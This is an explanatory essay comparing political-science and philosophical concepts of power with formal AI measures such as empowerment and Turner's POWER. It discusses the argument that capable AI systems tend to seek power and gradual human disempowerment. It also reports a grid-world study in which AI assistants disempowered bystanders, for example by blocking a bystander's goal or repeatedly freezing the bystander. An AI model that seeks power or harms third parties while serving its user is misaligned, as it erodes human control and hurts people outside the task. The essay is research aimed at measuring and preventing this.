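# Concepts of power in political science and philosophy compared with formal AI measures of power

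## What do social scientists and AI researchers each mean by power?

Power is a basic concept in political science, sociology and political philosophy, but scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some mean a person's ability to get things done. Others mean a hold that one person or group has over another, but disagree about whether it must appear in open conflict or can exist without being used.

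Since at least 2005, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have also been defining power, but mathematically. They describe a small world exactly, place an agent in it (a person, an animal, a robot or a program), and write a formula that assigns a number to the agent's situation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for measuring power this way. The first is that without some way to measure power, nobody can recognise that an AI system is amassing it. The second is that people may lose control to such systems through many small transfers, each unremarkable, which only continuous measurement would reveal.

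### Two definitions from social science

In *Power*, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938) defined power as "the production of intended effects". By this definition, a person has power to the extent that they achieve what they set out to achieve, whether or not other people are involved. Russell describes the love of power as a desire to produce effects on the outer world, "whether human or non-human", so moving a boulder counts as well as influencing a parliament.

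Russell thought of power as a quantity, but he could compare amounts of it only in easy cases. If two people want similar things, and the first gets everything the second gets and more, the first has more power. He also imagined two artists who both want to paint good pictures and get rich, where one succeeds only at painting and the other only at getting rich. Russell saw no way to tell which of them has more power, though he allowed that someone who achieves many intended effects has, roughly, more power than someone who achieves few.

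The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, instead defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis of that probability. A castaway who builds a house and grows food has a good deal of power in Russell's sense but none in Weber's, because nobody else is on the island to resist. If a minister forces a law through a hostile parliament and the law has the opposite of its intended effect, the minister has shown power in Weber's sense but much less in Russell's.

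Weber thought his definition was too broad to be of much use in sociology, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to impose their will. He therefore added a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* (his translator's "imperative control"), the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. A bank that can force its rivals into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if it can expect them to obey its orders because they are orders. Robert Dahl, an American political scientist, later defined A's power over B as A's ability to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. William Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* restates Dahl's definition with two conditional probabilities.

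Both older definitions sound mathematical, since Russell calls power a quantity and Weber calls it a probability, but neither man said how to calculate it. Russell's example of the artists shows why this is hard. Anyone who writes a formula for power has to give each artist a number, which means deciding how much painting counts relative to money. Much of the difference between the AI measures comes from how their inventors made that decision.

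### Markov decision processes and the four rooms

Most of these measures are defined in a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step in a world that may respond partly by chance. The modeller specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a reward to each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy has the largest expected total discounted reward.

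In this example, there are two people, A and B, and B spends each day in exactly one of four rooms. Room 1 has no lock, and A holds the keys to Rooms 2, 3 and 4. When those doors are unlocked, B ends up in whichever room B chooses. If A has locked them, B ends up in Room 1 whichever door B tries. If nobody interferes, B chooses each room equally often.

This can be modeled as a Markov decision process with four states (the room B is in) and four actions (the door B tries). When A locks up, the actions stay the same and only their results change. B's habit of picking the rooms equally often describes what B does rather than what B could do, and the first three measures below don't use it. It matters as a baseline because it shows what would have happened if A had not exercised any power.

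### Four formal measures

The simplest measure is the option count, the number of distinct outcomes an agent can bring about from where it stands:

N(s) = the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about from state s

For B it is 4 with the doors open and 1 with three of them locked. A similar idea appeared earlier in board games. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, recall that Othello strategy improved sharply when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves a player can make in a position. Mobility was meant to help players choose between positions when nobody can calculate to the end of the game. Other things being equal, the player with more moves is better off.

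These measures count the different outcomes an agent can reach rather than the moves it can make, because different moves can have the same result. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), describes the first maze used to study them. An agent on a grid can step north, east, south or west or stay put, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. Two moves give it 25 possible sequences, but these lead to only 13 different squares on open floor and 3 at the closed end of a straight corridor, so the option count is 13 or 3.

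A bare count of the rooms B could end up in can miss the effect of chance. Suppose a porter stands in the corridor and, on a random half of days, ignores B's choice and picks one of the four rooms by lot. B could still end up in any of them, and can still make any one of them the most likely. The count is still 4, even though B has clearly lost some control over the outcome.

Klyubin and colleagues dealt with this by borrowing from information theory, the mathematics that Claude Shannon developed for messages sent over noisy lines. They treat the agent's actions as the message sent and what the agent later senses as the message received. Channel-capacity empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that the actions can carry to the later state:

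𝔈(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state S′ when the action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action A is known. Their difference, the mutual information I, is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) the agent could use to choose its actions, so the result depends on what the agent could do rather than what it usually does.

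With the doors open, uncertainty about B's room is greatest when B is equally likely to try each of the four doors. It is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. Knowing which door B tried removes all of that uncertainty, so B has 2 bits of channel-capacity empowerment. With three doors locked, B is in Room 1 whatever B does, and the figure is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues show that in any world without chance, the measure is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart, so it is just the option count on a logarithmic scale. With the unreliable porter, the option count stays at 4, but channel-capacity empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 0.45.

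Klyubin and colleagues wanted a utility function that nobody would have to redesign for each new task, a score that an organism or a robot could use to decide which situations to prefer. This purpose had little to do with politics. They saw sugar around a bacterium, social rank in a troop of chimpanzees and money in a bank account as special cases of having more options. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared. Because the score was meant to guide the agent itself, the original definition counts only effects that the agent can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, Klyubin and colleagues do not count it as control that you have. Someone who studies B's power from outside may want to count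 such effects. In the four-room example this choice makes no difference, since B can see which room B is in.

POWER, in capitals, came out of a dispute about AI safety. Some researchers had argued that highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and others had replied that this was to read human instincts into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to turn the claim into something they could prove, for which they needed a definition. They took one from philosophy, the "dispositional" view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, while noting that philosophers have many others. In a Markov decision process, the most an agent could collect under a given reward function shows how well it could do at that goal. Averaging over many reward functions shows how well it could do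 at goals in general:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for the agent's current state, V(s) is the largest expected total reward it could collect from that state on, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of goals. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor in front turns a sum over endless days, which would grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into something like a daily average.

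To apply this to B, suppose each room's worth is drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. With the doors open, B's best plan is to go to the best room tomorrow and return to it every day after. The total is R(s) plus the best room's worth times γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves the worth of the best room, so B's POWER is the average value of the best of four draws. The chance that all of n draws fall below some number x between 0 and 1 is xⁿ, so the best of them averages n/(n + 1). B's POWER is therefore 0.8 with the doors open and 0.5, the average of a single draw, with three doors locked.

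Unlike channel-capacity empowerment, POWER does not fall to zero when B has no choice left, because B still gets Room 1, which is worth something on average. POWER also rises by less each time the number of rooms doubles. Going from four rooms to eight adds one bit of channel-capacity empowerment but raises POWER only from 0.8 to 0.89. Under the unreliable porter, POWER is 0.65, halfway between its values in the open and locked cases, whereas channel-capacity empowerment loses more than three quarters of its value. The results differ because channel-capacity empowerment measures how precisely B can control the outcome, while POWER measures how well B can expect to do.

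POWER depends on the assumed distribution of goals. If the only goal under consideration is to be in Room 1, locking the other doors doesn't reduce B's POWER, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable distribution can give even a dead end the highest possible POWER. They therefore swap the goals around among the states and check which situation gives more POWER more often. Suppose one of the four rooms is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. If the valuable room is Room 1, B has the same POWER whether the doors are open or locked. If it is any of the other three, B has more POWER with the doors open. In this sense, more options mean more POWER for most goals.

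The second assumption is that the agent knows the best thing to do. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some ticket would win if you chose it, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win. For agents with limited knowledge, they offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible one. This can give a much lower value. If B cannot tell the doors apart and has to pick blindly, the variant gives 0.5 with every door open, which is what POWER gives with three of them locked.

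In his thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) thought POWER seemed better than channel-capacity empowerment as a measure of an agent's power. An earlier paper by Turner and colleagues gives two reasons. Empowerment depends on how many steps ahead one chooses to look, and in one small world the result keeps alternating between odd and even numbers of steps. The usual formula also considers only the final state, so it gives the same value to two worlds even though only one lets the agent choose which states it passes through on the way. The second problem seems repairable, as Turner and colleagues partly concede. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues instead measure the channel capacity to the whole sequence of states. Over a week with the doors open, B then has 14 bits, 2 for each day, while the final-state version gives only the 2 bits of the last day. The choice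 between POWER and empowerment depends on what the measure is for. Klyubin and colleagues had reason to leave goals out because they wanted a score that didn't depend on any particular goal.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines a fourth measure, goal-attainment power, as part of an objective for AI systems that is meant to protect human power. The measure is log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, where C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that a person pursuing goal g would attain it, given a model of how people behave. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so the measure favours reliable success over gambles.

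### Changing the social facts

When A locks three doors, the first three measures all fall, and political theorists have no reason to object. The cases are harder when A leaves every door open. A might hold the keys and be able to lock the doors at any time, or might persuade B to want only Room 1, so that B goes there every day. Theorists of power disagree about what A has done to B in such cases, and some would deny that A has exercised power at all.

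We can test a formula without settling that dispute by changing one social fact, holding the rest of the story fixed, and checking whether the result changes. If it doesn't, the fault may lie with the model rather than the formula. For example, if the model's states record only which room B is in, no formula could detect a key in A's pocket. We should therefore test each formula on both the original model and one that includes A and the keys.

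## Do formal measures capture power to act or power over other people?

When A locks three doors, B loses some ability to go where B likes, and A shows control over B. Political theorists call B's ability power-to, meaning the ability to bring about outcomes. They call A's control power-over, a relation in which one party can affect what another does, wants or can do. All four measures described so far assign a number to B. Whether we can also learn anything about A from these numbers depends partly on how the two kinds of power are related, which theorists disagree about.

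The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) classes Weber's and Dahl's definitions as power-over. It classes Thomas Hobbes's definition of power, a person's present means to some future good, as power-to. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defended power-to by pointing out that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, argued in 1974 against defining power as power-to because this hides the conflict between people, which he thought mattered most in the study of power. By 2005 he had changed his mind and thought of power as a potential that its holder may never use.

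On this later view, which the philosopher Amy Allen shares, power-over is one kind of power-to, the ability to impose one's will on others. Pitkin and the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg think that the two concepts are fundamentally different and that building a single account of both is a mistake.

Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, took a third position, that power-to and power-over are two aspects of one concept. Theorists usually separate the two on the grounds that power-over is a relation between people while power-to is a disposition of one person. Pansardi replied that power-to, at least in social life, also consists of relations. *Conversation analysis and power* quotes her as saying that both involve "the changing of someone else's incentive structure" and obtaining a specific outcome. For example, a customer can get a loaf of bread because money gives the baker a reason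 to hand it over, and a robber can get the same loaf because a threat gives the baker a different reason.

Peter Morriss, a political theorist who treats power as an ability, replied that our dependence on one another is an important fact about how we live but not part of the concept of power. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) found the exchange inconclusive. Even if Pansardi is right, we can tell the customer from the robber only by looking at the baker's situation as well as who ends up with the bread.

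Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, offers a way to record this information. In Kolodny's restatement (*Partners and Patients*, 2023), an agent's social power is a capacity to bring about a type of outcome with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. A full description of someone's power must therefore include who has it, what outcome they can bring about, whose help they need, and whose resistance they can overcome.

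### Other people as part of the environment

The formal measures include the agent and the outcomes but have no place for helpers or resisters. A Markov decision process has only one agent, so the modeller has to put everyone else into the probabilities that describe how the world responds. Suppose a third person, C, takes action c in state s with probability π(c | s). The modeller averages over what C might do:

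P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_c π(c | s) P(s′ | s, a, c)

C does not appear on the left-hand side. The option count and channel-capacity empowerment depend only on these probabilities, and POWER depends on them and the distribution of goals. The measures therefore give the same results for worlds with the same probabilities and goals, whether those worlds contain a willing helper, a frightened servant, or only machinery. Goal-attainment power uses a model of how people behave, but once the modeller has fixed that model, the formula measures only the person's chances of success.

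The result therefore measures what Morriss calls "ableness", the outcomes a person can bring about under actual conditions. He contrasts it with ability, which is what they could do if conditions were different. When A locks the doors, B still has the ability to walk into Room 3, because B's legs work, but no longer has the ableness to do it. Pansardi thinks that ableness is what "power" means and needs no name of its own.

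We can also measure A's power by making A the agent. Suppose A's only choice each morning is whether to lock all three doors or none, and A later sees where B is. If A locks them, B is in Room 1. If A doesn't, B is equally likely to be in any of the four rooms. A's channel-capacity empowerment is about 0.56 bits. This is less than the 1-bit maximum for two actions because B is sometimes in Room 1 even when the doors are unlocked.

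If B were a box on a trolley that rolled into a random room when the doors were open and came to rest in Room 1 when they were locked, A would still have 0.56 bits. This would still be power in Russell's sense but not in Weber's, because a box has no will and cannot resist.

We can distinguish B from the box by applying the measure to them too. By locking the doors, A reduces B's channel-capacity empowerment from 2 bits to 0. The box has no actions, so its empowerment is 0 bits either way. We could therefore define A's power over B as A's ability to change B's power-to, which is close to how Allen and Lukes relate the two concepts.

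This definition still leaves out whether B objects and whether A is acting for B's good. A parent who shuts a stair gate reduces a toddler's options, just as a jailer reduces a prisoner's. Pansardi notes that Lukes came to accept in 2005 that some power over people can benefit them or at least not harm them.

### Power and luck

People can also get what they want without having any power. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry asked whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Keith Dowding, a political scientist who took up the distinction, defined luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying". He defined power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, whatever the other people involved prefer.

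Voting shows how to separate the two. Suppose a committee is choosing between two options, the other members vote by tossing coins, and B's preference has nothing to do with theirs. Let D be the probability that B is decisive, meaning that B's vote settles the result. When B is decisive, B always gets the preferred option. Otherwise the other members have already settled the matter, and B happens to like the result half the time. So

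P(success) = D + (1 − D)/2 = 1/2 + D/2

The 1/2 is luck, and D/2 is what having a vote adds. On a committee of three that decides by majority, the other two members split half the time, so D is 1/2 and B succeeds 3/4 of the time. If a dictator decides instead, D is 0, but B still succeeds half the time. If B's tastes always match the dictator's, which breaks the assumption that they are unrelated, B succeeds every time but is never decisive. Judging power by counting successes would therefore rank someone who shares the dictator's tastes above a voting member of the committee.

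POWER includes luck in much the same way. The 0.5 that B keeps with three doors locked is all luck, since B didn't pick the room. With every door open, B would average the same 0.5 by walking through a door at random, so only 0.3 of B's 0.8 comes from being able to choose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) objects that POWER "conflates control with expected luck". An agent that gets high rewards whatever it does has high POWER, even though it controls nothing.

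Locking B up can even raise B's POWER. Suppose A locks B in a fifth, luxurious room whose value is drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1. B's POWER is now 0.9, more than the 0.8 B had when free to choose among four ordinary rooms. Turner and colleagues' method of swapping goals among the states helps, because any of the five rooms could have the higher range of values, and in four of the five cases B has more POWER with the ordinary rooms open than locked in the fifth. But swapping doesn't remove the 0.5 that B gets from luck in the original example.

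An obvious fix is to subtract what B would get by choosing at random, which leaves 0 with the doors locked and 0.3 with them open. This works well here because the four doors are alike. In other cases, it's less clear whether to compare B's best choice with a random one, with B's habits, or with doing nothing.

Channel-capacity empowerment does not need such a correction, because it is 0 when B's actions make no difference. Oberman accepts that it measures control rather than luck, but rejects it as a measure of what a person has lost because it does not depend on what the person values. If A permanently seals one of the four rooms, B's empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.58, whether B loved that room or had never wanted to enter it.

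Dowding's definition raises a further problem, because other people's preferences can be a source of luck. Suppose B wants to be in Room 2, and A, who doesn't care what B wants, happens to prefer keeping Room 2 open and the other two lockable rooms shut. B is certain to succeed, but would have had a 1/3 chance if A had been equally likely to favour any of the three. A formula that takes A's actual behaviour as fixed therefore counts B's luck as power. To measure power as Dowding defines it, the modeller would have to vary A's tastes and recalculate.

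Pansardi instead concludes from Dowding's definition that power-to is already social. If having power means getting what you want whatever others prefer, it includes the ability to override their preferences.

### POWER in games with several players

Turner mentored a project that extended POWER to several agents. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, asks how well one player could do, averaged over the goals that player might have, if everyone else kept to their current strategies:

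POWERᵢ(σ) = E over goals g [ max over a of E[ rᵢ(g, a, σ₋ᵢ) ] ]

Here σ lists every player's strategy, σ₋ᵢ lists the strategies of everyone except player i, and rᵢ is player i's reward from taking action a. In a team project, for example, your POWER is highest if your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest if they sabotage you.

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. Stavrianos's main result is a proof that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that total. This is because a player's best available reply is worth at least as much as their current strategy, so each player's POWER is at least their expected reward, and the expected rewards add up to the total. The two sums are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

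For example, suppose A and B play hide-and-seek. Each picks one of the four rooms, this time with every door open. A gets 1 point if they meet and B gets 1 point if they don't.

| How they play | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always pick Room 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B picks at random, A always picks Room 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Both pick at random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

In the first row A is already winning, and B could win by going anywhere else. When B learns to hide at random, B's POWER stays at 1 but A's falls to 0.25, because A can no longer exploit B's mistakes. Stavrianos expects that, more generally, as agents become more capable, gains in one agent's POWER will tend to reduce another's. The theorem supports this only where interests are completely opposed. Stavrianos suspects, but has not proved, that players with identical goals can all have as much POWER as possible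 at once.

One reader of the post replied that better play obviously leaves opponents less room to get what they want. The reader later became more enthusiastic, but pointed out that the definition creates a new problem, since we now have to work out the other players' strategies.

Multi-agent POWER is still a form of power-to. It is calculated from everyone else's behaviour, regardless of who caused that behaviour. In the discussion under the post, Turner gives an example that he considered outside the project's scope. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If A convinces B that A will tear off the steering wheel, B has to swerve. A has gained power over B by reducing A's own options from two to one. A's POWER is high when B swerves, but it would be just as high if B had swerved to avoid a cat.

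### Dominance, bargaining power and getting what you want

In *Three Notions of “Power”*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth distinguishes dominance, the ability to make others back down, from two other things that people call power. Zhu Di, who ruled China from 1402 to 1424, had dominance. Foreign envoys brought him gifts and made a show of submission, but he sent them home with presents that were often worth more. Wentworth takes this as a sign that the emperor's dominance did not give him much bargaining power. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, presumably had a lot of bargaining power in the form of money after Facebook bought the company for $1 billion in 2012, but he had few people to command because Instagram had only 13 employees.

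Benjamin Jesty was an English dairy farmer who knew that milkmaids who caught cowpox became immune to smallpox. During an outbreak in 1774, he infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them. Smallpox killed Louis XV of France in the same year, despite his authority and wealth. Jesty had power in the sense of getting what he wanted.

The emperor is the weakest of these examples, since he may have been paying for the show of submission rather than losing a bargain. Still, the example of Louis XV shows that rank and money can both fail to get someone what they want.

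Wentworth argues that dominance and bargaining power can each be put, at least roughly, on a single scale. If Bob backs down to Alice and Carol backs down to Bob, Carol will usually back down to Alice, so the three can be ranked. In a large market, bargaining power amounts to money. The ability to get what you want is harder to put on one scale, because knowing how to prevent smallpox doesn't help anyone prove a theorem. Russell's two artists were hard to compare for the same reason. Yet option counts reduce this ability to a single number by counting outcomes, and POWER does so by averaging over goals.

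Wentworth expects highly capable agents, including future AI systems, to rely less on dominance, which he thinks evolved as a crude way for animals to avoid damaging fights. A commenter disagreed, arguing that dominance will stay crucial because defence, law and taxation depend on it. If the commenter is right, a measure of what each agent could achieve with everyone else's behaviour held fixed would leave out much of what matters.

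### An assistant and a bystander

An AI system can also affect people it was never meant to deal with. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulations on a grid of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and bystander each head for a goal square, and when one of them reaches it, a new goal appears elsewhere. An AI assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes. Its training reward depends only on the user.

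The researchers trained one version of the assistant to maximise the user's "effective empowerment". This is the mutual information between a person's actions and their later position under one particular way of choosing actions, whereas channel-capacity empowerment is the maximum over all ways of choosing them. If B went to Room 1 every day out of habit, B's effective empowerment would be 0 bits even with every door open, but B's channel-capacity empowerment would still be 2 bits. In the simulations, the difference is smaller than this example suggests, because Yang and colleagues don't estimate effective empowerment from people's habits. They try each possible first move equally often, let everyone move at random otherwise, and record where the person is after three steps.

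They then compared the bystander's effective empowerment over a whole episode with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. If it was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the bystander as disempowered. They did this for 400 randomly generated layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and repeated the test with a second version of the assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

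| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's effective empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The bystander lost out in several ways. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user never needed to go to that corner.

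When assistants could freeze the bystander for three steps, those trying to infer the user's goal did so repeatedly. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that got in the user's way. Assistants that maximised the user's effective empowerment had less reason to freeze anyone, because their calculation already assumed the bystander would move at random.

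Whether the assistant had power over the bystander depends on the definition. Weber's definition fits poorly because nothing in the assistant's objective concerned the bystander's will. *Reconceptualizing solidarity as power from below* explains that Allen's broader definition of power-over includes unintentionally constraining other people's choices, which describes these results well. The assistant treated the bystander as a moving obstacle, much as a single-agent measure treats everyone except the agent.

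The researchers also had the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's effective empowerment. They tested this joint objective on a separate set of 110 layouts, where each person had to collect a key before going to the goal. An assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In those 106, the joint objective raised the bystander's effective empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander earned significantly more reward than with the user-only assistant, but the user earned significantly less.

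These are small simulations, and the simulated people never learn to work around the assistant, as real people might. The joint objective also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic when there are many of them. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, but acknowledge there is no ground truth about whom an assistant should put first.

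## Can power over someone be defined as getting them to do what they otherwise would not?

To say how much A affects B, we have to compare what B does with what B would have done without A. *The Concept of Power* (Dahl, 1957) makes this comparison part of its definition of power, which is getting someone to do what they otherwise would not. Suppose a man on a street corner commands passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have anyway, and most people would think him mad if he claimed power over them. A policeman who makes traffic turn left when most of it would have gone straight does have power over the drivers.

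### From an intuition to a subtraction

Dahl thought that "the President has power over Congress" was true but told us very little. A fuller statement would give the base, means, scope and amount of the President's power. The base is the resources he can draw on, such as patronage, the veto and his standing with voters. The means are what he does with them, such as promising someone a judgeship. The scope is the set of responses he can bring about, such as passing a bill or holding hearings. The amount is a difference between two probabilities:

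M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Here w is something A does, x is B's response, and the vertical bar means "given that". If the Senate votes for a tax increase with probability 0.4 when the President appeals for it on television, and 0.1 when he doesn't, M is 0.3. Dahl also imagined a student, Jones, whose probability of reading a book over the holidays is 0.01, whether or not Dahl asks him to. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the probability rises to 0.99. Dahl's power over Jones is therefore 0 when he asks and 0.98 when he threatens.

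M can also be negative. If a father asks his son to stay at home and mow the lawn, and the request makes the boy go swimming instead, the father has what Dahl called negative power. Riker's *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* points out that this is still an ability to influence someone. A father who expects the reaction can get what he wants by asking for the opposite.

In the four-room example, let w be A locking three doors and x be B spending the day in Room 1. Locking the doors raises the probability of x from 1/4 to 1, so M is 0.75. For each of the other three rooms, M is −0.25. These four values would add up to 0 whatever A did, because B is always in exactly one room. We therefore can't add them to find A's total power. If x is instead B trying a particular door, M is 0, because the locks change where B ends up but not which door B tries.

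The 0.75 also means that B would have gone somewhere else on three days out of four. This reading works only because locking the doors never keeps B out of Room 1. In other cases, opposite effects can cancel out in M. Suppose A orders two people into Room 1. The first, who was going elsewhere, obeys. The second, who was already on the way to Room 1, turns round out of spite. One of the two ends up in Room 1 with or without the order, so M is 0 for the pair, even though A changed what both did. Dahl's claim that the absence of power is equivalent to statistical independence is therefore too strong.

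### Ranking the senators

Dahl compared two people's power by the scope of the responses they could get, the number of people who responded, and how much they changed the probability of a response (M). If two of these are equal, we can compare people on the third, but otherwise he saw no valid way to combine them. For example, he could get each of ten students to come to an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He didn't think anyone could say who had more power without first deciding that the two kinds of response were comparable, which researchers had to do according to the purpose of their study.

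Dahl, James March and a colleague named Nasatir tried this out on the 34 US senators who held office continuously from early 1946 to late 1954. Ideally, they would have known whether each senator worked for a bill, worked against it or did nothing. Call the probabilities that the Senate passes the bill in these three cases p₁, p₂ and p₃. A senator's power when working for a bill is p₁ − p₃, and his power when working against it is p₃ − p₂. Dahl added the two:

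M* = (p₁ − p₃) + (p₃ − p₂) = p₁ − p₂

He welcomed this result, because the records showed only how senators voted, and nobody could tell from a vote when a senator had done nothing. But without p₃, the baseline, M* compares two things a senator might do and leaves out what would have happened if the senator had done nothing.

The three researchers compared senators in pairs. One senator ranked above another if the Senate was more likely to pass a bill when the first supported it and the second opposed it than when their positions were reversed. They could tabulate only 158 of the 561 possible pairs for foreign policy and 206 for tax and economic policy. They then sorted the senators into three levels of influence on each subject. The table gives the number of senators in each combination of levels.

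| Influence on tax and economic policy | High on foreign policy | Medium on foreign policy | Low on foreign policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Half of the twelve senators with high influence on taxes had low influence on foreign policy. Senator McCarran ranked last on foreign policy but seventh on taxes. Only George, Hoey and Maybank ranked high on both. Dahl found the results roughly consistent with common knowledge about the Senate, and observers did regard George as its most powerful member. However, Hoey's place near the top illustrates a fault in the method.

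### The senator who only predicts

A senator who never tries to persuade anyone could still have an M* of 1, the highest possible value, if he always guessed correctly how the majority would vote and voted the same way. The Senate would then pass every bill he supported and defeat every bill he opposed. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and noted that the Senate has power over such a senator while he has none over it. A "satellite" copies one powerful colleague instead. Dahl had no evidence that Hoey did this, but if Hoey had always copied George, he would have ranked as high as George without influencing anybody.

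Dahl proposed treating a chameleon's vote as if the senator had done nothing. This requires records of what senators did before they voted, and he doubted that anyone would have enough of them. He ended the paper with a dialogue between a theorist and an "operationalist" who wants to give up the concept of power because researchers can't measure it. The theorist replies that a clear definition at least lets us see what is wrong with the measures we have to use.

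Better records would not always be enough, though. Suppose the chameleon announces his guess a week before the vote, and his colleagues hear it but ignore it. Dahl also required that A's act come before B's response and that there be some connection between them. The announcement meets both conditions, and M* is still 1.

The trouble lies in the words "given that". A conditional probability is what we should expect on learning that A acted, and A's act may go along with B's response without producing it. In causal models, a method that the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop, we ask instead what would happen if someone outside the system made A act. Pearl writes this as do(w), and the amount of power becomes

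M_do = P(x | do(w)) − P(x | do(not w))

The two formulas can give different results even in the example of the President's appeal. Suppose televised appeals never persuade any senator, and the President appeals only for promising tax bills. Promising bills pass with probability 0.4 and hopeless ones with probability 0.1. M is then 0.3, but M_do is 0, because making him appeal for a hopeless bill would not help it. If we set the chameleon's vote by tossing a coin, the bills he supports pass no more often than those he opposes, except in the rare case where his vote is decisive. The same test distinguishes Hoey from George, because changing George's position would change Hoey's, but not the reverse.

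Before Dahl wrote, Herbert Simon had proposed in 1953 that "A has power over B" should mean that A's behaviour causes B's behaviour. According to *Herbert Simon's Causality*, a history of his work on the subject, he held that X causes Y if changing X alters Y but changing Y doesn't alter X. This asymmetry need not depend on which comes first. March (1955), in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence*, cites Simon on causation and warns against inferring influence from correlation. The premiers of Hungary and Romania seemed to change their behaviour together, but this didn't show that either influenced the other, because both might have been following Moscow.

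Dahl knew of this work but avoided deciding whether power was a kind of cause, because he did not want to take on the philosophical problems of causation. His chameleon example shows the drawback of that choice. Defining power in terms of interventions solves the problem of definition, but researchers still need data. They cannot randomly assign senators' positions, so they have to assume which variables affect which, and a wrong assumption gives a wrong estimate of power.

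### When A never has to act

Suppose B knows that A wants B in Room 1 and would lock the other doors if B went anywhere else. B therefore goes to Room 1 every day, and A never touches the keys. M and M_do are both 0, because B will be in Room 1 today whether or not A locks anything, yet B is there because of A. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. Another example is a legislator who drops a bill because the president would veto it.

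Jack Nagel, a student of Dahl's, dealt with the problem in *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975) by defining power as a causal relation between A's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. We can test for this power by changing what A wants. If A wants B in Room 1, B goes there with probability 1. If A stops caring and B learns of it, B goes back to choosing at random, and the probability falls to 1/4. The difference is 0.75, which equals the power A had by locking the doors. Baldwin reports in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl added A's preferences to his own definition in 1976 in response to Nagel's book. Baldwin considers this the one important revision Dahl made to the 1957 concept.

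Under Nagel's definition, A can also have power in cases where many people would say A has none. If B goes to Room 1 only to please A, an old friend who has no keys, A's preference still causes the outcome, and the amount of power is still 0.75.

Scholars also dispute whether A must intend the result. Steven Lukes thought Dahl's 1957 definition was too broad because it covered accidents. Baldwin replies that "get" implies a purpose, as when a parent tells a son to get a haircut. That is a fair reading of the verb, but Dahl wrote that M, his measure of power, is independent of A's intent, so the formula covers accidents even if his verbal definition doesn't.

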